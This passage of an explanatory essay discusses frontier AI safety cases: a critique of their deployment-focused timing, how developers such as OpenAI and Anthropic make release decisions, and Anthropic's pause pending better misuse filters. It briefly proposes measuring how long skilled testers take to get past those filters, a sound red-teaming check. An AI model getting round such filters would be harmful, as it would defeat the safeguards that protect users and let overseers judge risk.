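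*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) offers a broader critique of frontier AI safety cases. In other industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system is retired, whereas frontier AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of careful decisions throughout their design and not just because they didn't crash during tests. They also find that most of the analysis is qualitative.

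The criticism of timing applies only partly to the misuse example, which uses numbers and where testing and correction continue after release. But the example treats the trained model as fixed, so the developer can only change the safeguards or who has access. A safety case that began earlier would give the developer more choices, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. Feakins and colleagues also note that frontier AI has no established standards for deriving safety requirements. Each developer therefore has to choose its own thresholds, and outsiders have little basis for judging whether they are strict enough.

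Putting numbers on confidence would not be enough to address the critique. A developer could report 99% confidence that a model's filters work and still have no record of why it trained the model to do the things the filters block.

### What developers base their decisions on

Published decisions about frontier models rest mostly on capability tests and judgement. Clymer and colleagues quote two examples from 2025. OpenAI reported that its models were close to its threshold for high risk, and Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards. Anthropic later activated those safeguards for a new release. "Substantial probability" is vague, but it was enough for this decision because preparing unneeded safeguards is usually less harmful than lacking needed ones.

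Anthropic went further in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so Anthropic, unlike California with Waymo, did not wait for a failure.

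These terms include a condition and some dates, but no level of confidence. "Until the filters improve" doesn't specify how much improvement is enough. If the company set a threshold in advance, such as a minimum time that skilled testers need to get past the filters, outsiders could check whether it had met its own condition before it resumed releases.

Anthropic also announced an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. This resembles a minimum evidence window, but a fixed number of days doesn't guarantee any particular amount of evidence. How much the company learns depends on which tests it runs in those two weeks and which results would make it wait longer.
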